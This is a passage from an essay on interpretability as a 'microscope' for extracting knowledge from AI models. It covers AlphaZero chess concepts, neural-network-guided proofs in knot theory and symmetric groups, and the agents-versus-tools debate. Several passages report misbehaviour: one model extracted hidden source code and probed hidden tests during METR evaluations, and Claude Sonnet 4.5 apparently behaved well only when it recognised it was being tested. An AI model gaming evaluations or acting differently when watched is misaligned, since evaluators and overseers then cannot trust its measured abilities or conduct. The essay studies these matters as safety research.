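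A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After an hour studying AlphaZero's calculations, a grandmaster might expect stranger moves and do better on the second set of puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level are less likely to be affected because they already look for unusual moves routinely. This is plausible, but the researchers could have tested it directly by having a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI student.

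Each set also had only four puzzles, so one set could easily be harder than the other, even though the researchers assigned puzzles to the sets at random. But the scoring may understate what the grandmasters learned. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

Some concepts may also have been too hard to teach this way, such as one that involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the teaching began. In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could try to hold on to the extra material, to which AlphaZero gave little weight.

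These results are best described as new hypotheses with some support. AlphaZero is so strong that its moves are probably good. It is much less certain that the 13 directions stand for 13 separate ideas, or that the grandmasters learned those ideas. Outsiders can't repeat the whole study, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But the puzzles are public, so another team could repeat the part with human players, using a control group, and attempt the rest with Leela, the open chess engine modelled on AlphaZero.

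It is also unclear how much the researchers gained by looking inside. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, which are outputs. The researchers used the activations to pick the examples and group them by concept. Chess players had already found patterns by reading AlphaZero's games, such as its tendency to advance pawns at the edges of the board. The grandmasters might have learned just as much from positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, which can be found without interpretability, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

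Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call for this kind of comparison in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They complain that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another, rather than showing that a method beats simpler alternatives. They still place the AlphaZero study among the best-validated work in the field and use it as their example of people learning from a superhuman model. The study deserves credit for testing its findings on people, which few interpretability studies do, but by Orgad and colleagues' standard, that part of the experiment is incomplete.

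### A pattern in knots

In mathematics, researchers can check a discovery much more thoroughly. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) describe two projects, one of them on knots, that used neural networks to look for relationships mathematicians could then prove.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string is bent, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, σ. Others describe the space around the knot using hyperbolic geometry, in which space is curved. The two kinds belong to quite separate parts of mathematics, but Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered link between them, so they trained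 a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed the project step by step in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). According to Davis, the network received about 12 geometric invariants for each of 2.7 million knots. It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons each, and it predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time. This was far better than chance, so the geometric invariants were related to the signature.

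The researchers then used attribution to find out which inputs mattered. The three that stood out were a number called the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number called the meridional translation, μ = a + bi. A second network trained on these three inputs alone did almost as well as the first.

From there the mathematicians worked by hand. They combined the three numbers into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

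slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

"Re" means the real part of a complex number. For illustration, if λ is 20 and μ is 1 + 2i, the slope is 20 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 4. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope, so it should be about 2 here. The researchers first guessed that the gap between 2σ and the slope could never exceed a limit that depended only on the knot's volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

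Several large data sets supported this guess, but it was wrong. The mathematicians constructed knots that broke the rule, using braids of a special form. They then found a version that they could prove:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c vol / inj³

Here c is a constant and inj, the injectivity radius, measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The full proof is in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021).

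This is confirmed new knowledge, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what the network did and any competent mathematician can check it. Having a proof also makes it less important to interpret the network correctly. Segerie points out that methods for highlighting influential pixels are often misleading, and the knot project used a similar attribution method. If it had highlighted the wrong inputs, the mathematicians would have wasted some time and proved nothing. They also retrained the network ten times to see how much the attributions varied.

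The mathematical result is stronger than the evidence that the project needed neural networks. Davis divides the project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. People chose the invariants, computed them with specialized software, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network contributed only the finding that three numbers largely determined the signature. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find this, because there were so few inputs and the formula was so simple.

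Davis says that he isn't an expert in machine learning or in either branch of mathematics, but his argument seems sound. The slope alone also predicts the signature 78% of the time, so the large network had found nothing beyond what one short formula contains. Researchers might not even have needed attribution or any other look inside the network. Twelve inputs can form only 220 groups of three, so a team could have trained a small network on each group and kept the group that predicted best, though this would have been clumsier.

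Even so, the knot result counts against Segerie's third case, because it shows that finding a deep pattern without exploration doesn't always require a system more capable than a great mathematician. Specialists had studied the subject extensively, but nobody had written down the link. A network picked it up from data without exploring anything. That network was nowhere near dangerous. Its only information about knots was a table of numbers, and Davies and colleagues say that such models take only hours to train on a computer with a single graphics processor.

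The project also supports the reply to his second case. Someone did have to explore, since only a deliberate search for counterexamples revealed that the first guess was wrong, but the mathematicians did this themselves.

Segerie could fairly answer that he was writing about large models such as GPT and explicitly set aside the interpretability of small ones. The knot project shows that people can extract unknown facts from a small network trained for one question, when they already suspect that there is an answer. It doesn't show that they can do this with a language model trained on most of the internet.

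### A surprise about symmetry

The other project in Davies and colleagues better shows the value of looking inside a model. It concerns the symmetric groups, which describe all the ways of rearranging a set of objects. For certain pairs of rearrangements, mathematicians can draw a network of points and lines called a Bruhat interval. They can also calculate a short formula called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which matters in several branches of mathematics. For 40 years they had conjectured that the network alone determines the polynomial, but nobody knew how to calculate the polynomial from the network.

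These diagrams are so large that people find it hard to develop intuition about them. Davis mentions some with 362,880 points, while the polynomials in the same data have degree at most four. Nobody could test all the parts of such a diagram one by one, as researchers could have done with the 12 knot invariants.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the diagram, using about 24,000 examples by Davis's count. It predicted the individual coefficients with accuracies between 63% and 98%. The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the diagram. When they gave the network only the part that earlier mathematical work had suggested, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%. They discovered this from the network's behaviour, using only its scores.

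The researchers next used attribution to find the parts of each diagram that most affected the prediction, and looked at the lines in them. Each line stands for a swap of two objects. Swaps involving the first or last position appeared more often than expected, and swaps of neighbouring objects less often. The network had never received labels for the swaps, and nobody could have recovered them from the bare diagram. The pattern held when the researchers retrained the network ten times.

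The mathematicians hadn't expected this. When they thought about why the end positions might matter, they realized that every diagram splits naturally into two pieces. One is a hypercube, the extension of a square or cube to any number of dimensions. The other has the same structure as a diagram from the next smaller symmetric group. They proved that one can calculate the polynomial directly from these two pieces.

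That theorem is confirmed new knowledge, but it doesn't settle the old conjecture. Davis explains that a diagram may split in many ways, and the mathematicians had proved only that one of them works, without a method for finding it. They conjectured that every split works. They checked this on all of the roughly three million diagrams for up to seven objects, and on more than 130,000 for eight or nine objects, and found no exception. In 2021 their conjecture was still a hypothesis, though it had far more evidence than most hypotheses that come from a network. The knot project is a reason for some caution, because several large data sets had supported its first guess too.

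Davis agrees that simpler statistics would not have worked in this case and that the network gave the mathematicians information they hadn't anticipated, but he objects to the claim that it guided their intuition. In his view, they learned from it which features seemed important and which conjectures were worth studying, but any intuition they gained came from their own work. He adds that people needed deep knowledge of the problem at practically every stage, including the design of the network.

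His objection is mostly to the publicity, and it does little to weaken the case for microscope AI, which has always relied on people to do the understanding. But it does show how little the mathematicians learned about how the network worked. They used attribution to find which parts of the input the network depended on, but this did not reveal what the network calculated from those parts, and nobody translated its internal features into a rule. Extracting the knowledge that Olah hoped to get from Google Translate would require far deeper analysis.

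### Faces, proteins and patients

Mathematicians have two advantages that most scientists lack. They can prove their results, and they can often generate as many examples as they want. Davies and colleagues say their method is limited by its reliance on the second advantage, since it needs large data sets and a pattern that shows up in examples small enough to calculate. Medical researchers can't generate another million patients the way mathematicians can generate another million knots.

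A network trained directly on photographs can respond to a trait that nobody thought to list, which is a real advantage over simpler statistics. The study of judges and mugshots by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Sharkey and colleagues cite, shows this advantage. An ordinary regression can't learn much from raw pixels, so someone first has to list the traits that might matter, such as age or a smile, and rate every photograph for each of them. The regression can then test only the traits on that list.

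A trait found this way gives researchers a new hypothesis about judges. The trait may predict decisions only because it is correlated with something else that judges respond to, much as the text on the horse photographs was correlated with horses. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking people with legal experience to decide cases that are identical except for a photograph edited to change only that trait. Even then, the results would show how people decide in an experiment, which may differ from how judges decide in court.

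Biologists can at least recognize rediscoveries quickly, because they have large databases of known structures in proteins and genes. In projects such as InterPLM, which examines models trained on protein sequences, and the work on features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, they can compare each feature with these records. If a feature responds at sites already listed in the databases, it is a rediscovery. If it also responds at an unlisted site, the database may have a gap, and a laboratory can test whether the site does what the feature suggests. Biologists should also run standard sequence-comparison software, which may fill the same gap without a neural network.

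A feature that matches nothing in the records is the most interesting kind for microscope AI and the hardest to assess. It could reflect unknown biology or a quirk in how researchers collected the sequences. Schut and colleagues could test their unnamed chess concepts by teaching them to grandmasters and an earlier version of AlphaZero, then checking whether either played more like the later version. A biologist with an unnamed feature first has to work out what experiment would test it.

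One easier target is a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease, such as a substance in the blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente have worked on finding biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by interpreting a model. A biomarker doesn't have to cause the disease to be useful for diagnosis, so researchers can skip the most difficult inference, from prediction to cause. They still have to show that the marker works in patients from other clinics, whose samples other people collected and processed. They should also check whether an ordinary statistical model of the same measurements finds the same marker, because if it does, interpreting the model has added little.

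## Could microscopes do the work people want from agents?

Microscope AI relies on a person for every use of the model's knowledge, so its prospects depend on how much of the work people want done can tolerate the delay. A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease would be worth having even if people took five years to confirm it. But a warehouse robot has to close its gripper immediately, and a company that answers a million emails a month won't pay someone to think about each one.

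### Agents are worth more because they act

The best-known case for agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern argued that AI systems that only inform people will lose out to systems that act, because agents are worth more and also become more intelligent. The argument is about tool AI, but it applies at least as strongly to microscopes, whose users have to extract the information before they can act on it.

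The economic half of the argument starts from what people want. A driver wants to arrive, and advice about the best route is only a substitute. A trader wants the profit from a price gap that lasts a few microseconds, and has little use for an excellent tip about it. Any person left in such a process slows it down, and a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the limit. Even if the machine's part of the work became instantaneous, the human part would remain, so

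greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (human share of the total time)

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. As the program gets faster, the overseer accounts for more of the remaining delay, so removing the overseer brings a larger speedup.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by picking among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and the human's job shrank largely to preparing openings. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to correct them.

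Gwern conceded that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of a whole fleet of machines failing together might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but the pressure to adopt them would remain.

The short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan the available resources allow, the answer may be to let the tool act, because it is itself one of those resources and perhaps the most powerful. A microscope doesn't produce plans, so it can't recommend this. Its owners could still reach the same conclusion on their own, and they would already have a capable model to start from.

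### Agents learn more because they choose

Gwern gave more weight to the claim that agency makes a system better at prediction itself. A system can choose which parts of an input to give more computation, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, how to design its own network and which experiments to run. Gwern counted all of these choices as actions and listed many results in which making them well improved performance.

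Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemical kills cells in a dish above some sharp threshold between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a researcher wants to find the threshold to within 1 milligram. With doses picked at random, this takes a thousand dishes or more. If the researcher always tests the dose halfway between the highest safe one and the lowest deadly one, ten dishes are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε).

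Some data don't exist until someone acts. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a predictor trained on it would learn almost nothing about gripping. A system that controls the arm can improve by trying the movement it rates most likely to work, observing the result and trying again. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

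Gwern also offered a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it works like a tool, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance and ignores any harm the agent does while doing the task. Gwern admitted that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

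Much of the list doesn't require the kind of agent that worries safety researchers. Language models select which earlier words to draw on at each step, which makes them better predictors without giving them a goal in the world. The halving rule for the dishes takes a few lines of ordinary code. A developer could use all of this to train a predictor and then inspect it.

A more serious difficulty is that a microscope AI can't run experiments. People can run them instead, which is the reply to Segerie, but they will run fewer than an automated laboratory would and take longer to choose the next one. A predictor can also learn from an agent's records, as Leela's network did, but someone has to build the agent first.

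According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah mostly agreed with Gwern and doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. But he didn't accept that people have to build agents, because much better interpretability tools, or a change in what machine-learning researchers value, might make another approach possible.

### Two tests of competitiveness

Hubinger calls a proposal training-competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead could adopt it without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

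Predictors are affordable to train. In 2020, Hubinger took the success of GPT-2, an early language model, as a sign that developers would be able to train powerful ones competitively. Developers of agents often start with a predictor too, then train it further by reward. This further training can be expensive because the system has to generate its own data by acting and may need a great deal of it. A microscope developer avoids that expense but has the added expense of extraction, the work of finding out what the predictor has learned.

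A hypothetical example shows how much a developer's lead could depend on the time extraction takes. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals. It saves two months by skipping the training by reward, then spends nine months reading the predictor, and ends up a month behind. If better tools cut the reading to three months, it would still be five months ahead. Hubinger left the question open for this reason. In the knot project, training the network was the quick part, which suggests that reading takes most of the effort at present.

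Hubinger called performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the proposal. Microscopes are unlikely to provide fine motor control. They also won't help with small decisions so numerous that paying a person to make each one would cost too much. They have a good chance where people mainly want a few high-quality decisions, and his examples were the work of chief executives and AI research. Keeping a person involved adds little cost there, and may even be an advantage if other people find it easier to negotiate with a human.

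### How many hours the reader needs

The table uses an imaginary drug company as an example. All the numbers are invented, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

| Decision | Number per year | Human time for each | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which disease mechanism to pursue | 4 | 300 hours | 1,200 | less than 1 |
| Which compounds to make and test | 5,000 | 1 hour | 5,000 | about 3 |
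| How to answer a doctor or supplier | 2 million | 3 minutes | 100,000 | about 56 |
| How to correct a laboratory robot's grip | 500 million | 1 second | about 139,000 | about 77 |

One person can do all the reading needed to choose the mechanisms, and a better choice could be worth far more than that person's salary. The compounds need a small team. Answering queries takes a staff of 56, which is a serious cost if a rival has an agent that does it. Hiring more people can't solve the problem of the robot's grip, because corrections must arrive within a fraction of a second and extra staff don't make anyone faster.

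Delay can matter for the large decisions as well. The 300 hours of reading take one person two months. If the rest of a drug's development takes 118 months, removing the reader would save less than 2% of the time. But if agents cut the rest to 12 months, reading would take a seventh of the total time. If they cut the rest to two months, reading would take half, as in Gwern's trading example. Drug trials can't shrink that far because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, but software development doesn't have that limit.

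Carrying out a large decision also requires many small ones. After someone chooses which AI experiment to run, for example, writing the code involves thousands more decisions. A microscope could inform the choice of experiment, but someone or something else would have to write the code. Hubinger's example of AI research therefore fits microscopes less well than it first appears to.

The bottleneck is much less severe when people can read something once and use it many times. Suppose chemists spend 2,000 hours extracting and testing a rule about which compounds damage the liver. They can then write the rule into ordinary screening software, which can apply it to five million compounds without taking more of their time.

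### Knowledge that people can't follow

Microscope AI works only for knowledge that people can absorb. Critics object that any network worth having will be too complex for anyone to fully understand. People would then learn only a simplified account of it, which may leave out what made the network useful.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has replied that people may be able to do without those parts. In his scheme, a network learns from data, people extract from it a model they fully understand, and only that model affects the world. Because they understand the model before anyone uses it, they don't have to approve each action in real time. He thinks this is probably feasible for world models but not for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. In Go, for example, a complete world model is just the rules of the game, which fit on a page, but the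 best policy can be far beyond anything people understand. A player who threw away the parts of it nobody could follow would lose to one who kept them.

Dalrymple's reply depends on the hypothesis that the part of a world model people can understand is good enough. Researchers could test this hypothesis in each subject by comparing the full network's predictions with those of the readable part. In the knot project, the readable part predicted as well as the full network, and Cranmer and colleagues' formula for dark matter even predicted better than their network. But removing the unreadable part of InceptionV1 would probably remove most of its ability to tell dogs apart. It's hard to say in advance which of these cases a given disease will resemble.

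Discarding knowledge also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. If a network predicts harmful drug reactions correctly 90% of the time and its readable part only 75% of the time (again, invented numbers), a company that uses only the readable part will make worse predictions than a rival that trusts the whole network. But its chemists can see why a rule holds and are more likely to notice when it stops holding, for example in patients unlike those in the training data. It is unclear whether customers would pay for this.

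For policies, Dalrymple suggests a different safeguard. A program called a model checker would examine the entire network and try to prove that it has some property, such as never moving a robot arm faster than a certain speed. People would need to understand the software that verifies the proof, but not the proof or the network. If this is feasible for large networks, it could make some agents safer, but it isn't microscope AI, because nobody learns anything about the world from it.

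### Using what people learn to build systems that act

For the jobs that microscopes can't do, Hubinger returned to his suggestion that microscopes could teach people to build other systems safely. Engineers who learned from a predictor why objects slip could write a better program for the robot's grip and explain what the program would do. Alignment researchers who learned how a network develops bad objectives might be able to train an agent that doesn't develop them.

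If he is right, microscopes only have to produce knowledge that makes the next agent safer, and produce it in time. That is a much easier standard to meet than matching agents at their own jobs, but accepting it means giving up the goal of avoiding agents altogether.

A microscope also won't work for every job. Gripping depends on finely tuned sequences of movement, which are hard to derive from a list of facts about friction. The engineers may well end up training the arm by reward, which would make it an agent, though one whose task they understand better. That is fairly harmless in a gripper, but the safety of a general agent would depend on whether people had used the microscope to learn about the agent's objectives or only about the world.

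### What agents could do by late 2026

When Hubinger applied his tests in 2020, there was little evidence about general agents at work. There is now much more, and most of it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks. For each agent, they then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

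p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon and k measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person an hour or less. A business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should therefore care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one.

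Both horizons have grown very fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

These figures are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Agents can also cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task, and in others it used its trial submissions to get information about hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these runs.

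*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Reward training has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

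Agents also do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, agents managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths extrapolated from general capability scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if this accounts for a factor of ten, agents fall short of the extrapolations by a factor of three or four.

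In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test made up of long, realistic tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks at an average cost of $51.41 per attempt, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.29. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thought safety filters had lowered some of the scores, including Opus 5.5's. Counting failed attempts, each completed task cost about $430 with Opus 5.5 and $150 with Gemini. That may still be less than a specialist charges for a day, but the customer also has to find out which one in eight or nine results is good.

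### Where people still decide

Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic recently had a blockbuster stock-market launch, which suggests that investors expect a great deal from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence of how AI affects a company's output. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but considered that share very uncertain.

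There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

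Anthropic's employees thought they had gained far more. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. But suppose the figure is right, and suppose the company's research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the work 12 times and leaves the rest alone, Amdahl's law gives

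1 / ((1 − s) + s/12) = 1.9

and s comes to about 0.52. Nearly half of the work, measured by the time it used to take, would be going no faster than before. Large gains for individuals can therefore turn into much smaller gains for a firm.

People still direct the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that it advances mainly through people working with AI assistance and that few contributions are fully autonomous, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. For now, this is close to the situation in which Hubinger thought microscopes could compete with agents, where people make a few important decisions and need to understand more to make them well. Agents are also weakest at judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a review of OpenAI's newest model, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a system that solves extremely hard problems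 but has great trouble working out what its user wants.

However, the weaknesses of agents don't show that microscopes would do better. The people at Anthropic already have AI assistants, so they would need to learn something from a microscope that they couldn't learn from an assistant. Neither the grandmaster study nor the two mathematical projects tested this. Agents could also get better at judgement, although developers can't easily train it with rewards when nobody can check the answer quickly.

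In mathematics, agents now seem to be well ahead of microscopes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If a person read one line a minute, the first version would take 161 working years to read and the second a little over eight months.

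People therefore face the same human bottleneck whenever they want to understand agents' results. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem they haven't understood because the computer has checked it. Biologists have no such program to check an unexplained prediction about a disease, so they have to test it or find out what it is based on. If the test would take years and examining the model only months, a microscope could be worth having even in a laboratory that uses many agents.

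## How much research time interpretability needs

At present, examining a large model can take months even when the question is small. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to matter for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Methods this unreliable can't support medical decisions, so people who want microscope AI have to estimate how long it will take to develop better ones.

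### The runway argument

Interpretability's research runway is the time it needs before people can rely on its readings. The argument that it needs a long one has four steps:

1. A microscope is useful only if its readings are complete (they leave out nothing that matters), faithful (they describe what the network really computes) and checkable (people can test them without trusting whoever produced them).
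2. Today's tools fall far short of this on large models.
3. Models change faster than the tools improve.
4. The tools therefore won't catch up unless someone finds extra time, by speeding up interpretability or by slowing down the models.

The first step sets too high a standard for some microscopes. Inspectors who want to show that a model contains no internal optimizer need to read all of it, because the optimizer could be in any part they haven't read. But people can learn about knots or proteins from a partial reading. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots understood very little of how it worked, and their theorem is still true. A microscope for making discoveries should therefore take much less research time than one that developers can certify as safe.

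The third step also needs a qualification, because biologists can study one model for ten years while other developers release new ones. Their tools only need to work on that model. They fall behind only if newer models know much more about their subject, or if rivals using AI agents make the discoveries first.

### Olah's curve

The length of the runway depends partly on whether stronger models are harder to read. Olah thought they would often be easier. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a graph he used to explain how interpretability changes as models become more capable:

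- Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, one coefficient gives the price of an extra square metre.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that don't quite match the real thing.
- As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level.
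- Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become alien, so people find them harder to understand again.

This is a conjecture, and the comparison between two image classifiers supports only its third part. Evidence from chess hints at the last part. As AlphaZero grew stronger, probes for a conventional engine's measure of threats eventually became less accurate, though this result covers only one concept in one network.

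If the curve is right, it is more encouraging for auditors than for microscope users. Auditors mostly need to read models up to about human level, while microscope users want knowledge that people lack, much of which may be in models advanced enough to use alien concepts. Hubinger suspected that the final drop appears only because Olah assumed a human inspector, and that interpretability might keep rising, or level off, if inspectors had enough AI assistance. Even then, someone or something would have to explain the alien concepts to people.

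The curve also leaves out how many concepts a model has. A stronger model might have clearer concepts and still take longer to interpret, because it has many more of them.

### How a gap grows

An illustrative calculation shows why the speed of the tools matters so much. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might have a billion or more. Those figures would put the share found at about 3%.

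Suppose, using made-up rates, that the number of features in the newest model doubles every year, while the number that researchers can find and label doubles every 18 months.

| Year | Features in the newest model | Features people can read | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 30 million | 3% |
| 3 | 8 billion | 120 million | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 billion | 480 million | 0.75% |

After six years, the researchers can read 16 times as much as when they started, but their share of the newest model has fallen by three-quarters. They catch up only if their doubling time is shorter than the models':

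years to catch up = log₂(N/R) / (1/r − 1/m)

Here N is the number of features in the model at the start and R is the number people can read. The number people can read doubles every r years, and the number in the models doubles every m years. If r is six months and m is one year, catching up takes about five years. If r is 0.9 years instead, it takes about 45 years. If developers stop making larger models, the second fraction disappears, and even the slow tools in the table catch up in under eight years.

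The formula leaves out a lot. Listing a model's features doesn't explain how they work together, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of features. Nobody has measured either doubling time, so we can't use the example to estimate how much research time interpretability needs. It does show that a small difference in speed can lengthen the wait from a few years to several decades.

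### Amodei's estimates

Amodei compared good interpretability to an MRI scan, which shows what is wrong inside a patient. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that the field would have such a scan that worked reliably even on very advanced AI within five to ten years. He worried that the field might not have that long, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

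The dates of 2030 to 2035 are for a diagnostic scan. In Olah's account of what interpretability might achieve, a scan that finds most problems comes well before a microscope that makes people smarter. If he is right, those dates are early for a general microscope, although some narrow ones could arrive much sooner.

In late 2026, AI systems don't yet match Amodei's description, although they are improving quickly. The best agent in a recent test completed only 12% of long, realistic professional tasks. The 2027 goal for interpretability is harder to assess, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can tell whether a tool detects most of them. Anthropic's researchers have caught real misbehaviour with their tools, but they wrote in July 2026 that they weren't comfortable calling their newest reading method sufficient for monitoring. With about a year left, Anthropic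 seems unlikely to reach the goal in any strong sense.

Amodei also thought that democracies might use part of a lead over their rivals to work on interpretability, and that even one or two years could decide whether the scan works in time. The invented figures suggest that time gained through policy is worth far more if interpretability tools are already improving quickly. If models did not change for two years and the tools' reach doubled every 18 months, the readable share would rise from 3% to about 8%. If it doubled every six months, the share would reach 48%.

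### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving this work lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

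Later that year, the team explained its change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had expected classifiers built on readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It had also measured progress by how accurately and briefly the autoencoders described activations, but the descriptions always contained some error, and nobody could say how much was acceptable.

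Neel Nanda's team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which it describes as still far out of reach. One reason is that when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Another is that models now work through long conversations and use outside software, so a single pass through the network explains less of what they do. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarized him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

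The team now chooses a concrete task related to safety and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time in tests, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one direction, despite years of work on them.

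This is bad news for anyone who hopes to certify a model as free of optimization, but less so for microscope AI. Google DeepMind found that when researchers know what they are looking for, building a data set for it works better than using sparse autoencoders. But it still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, and microscope AI depends on that kind of discovery. The team also says it can't rule out achieving the more ambitious goals, given time and investment.

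### What researchers can read now

Anthropic traced circuits, the chains of features that lead to an answer, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but by 2025 researchers had found only a small number, mostly by hand.

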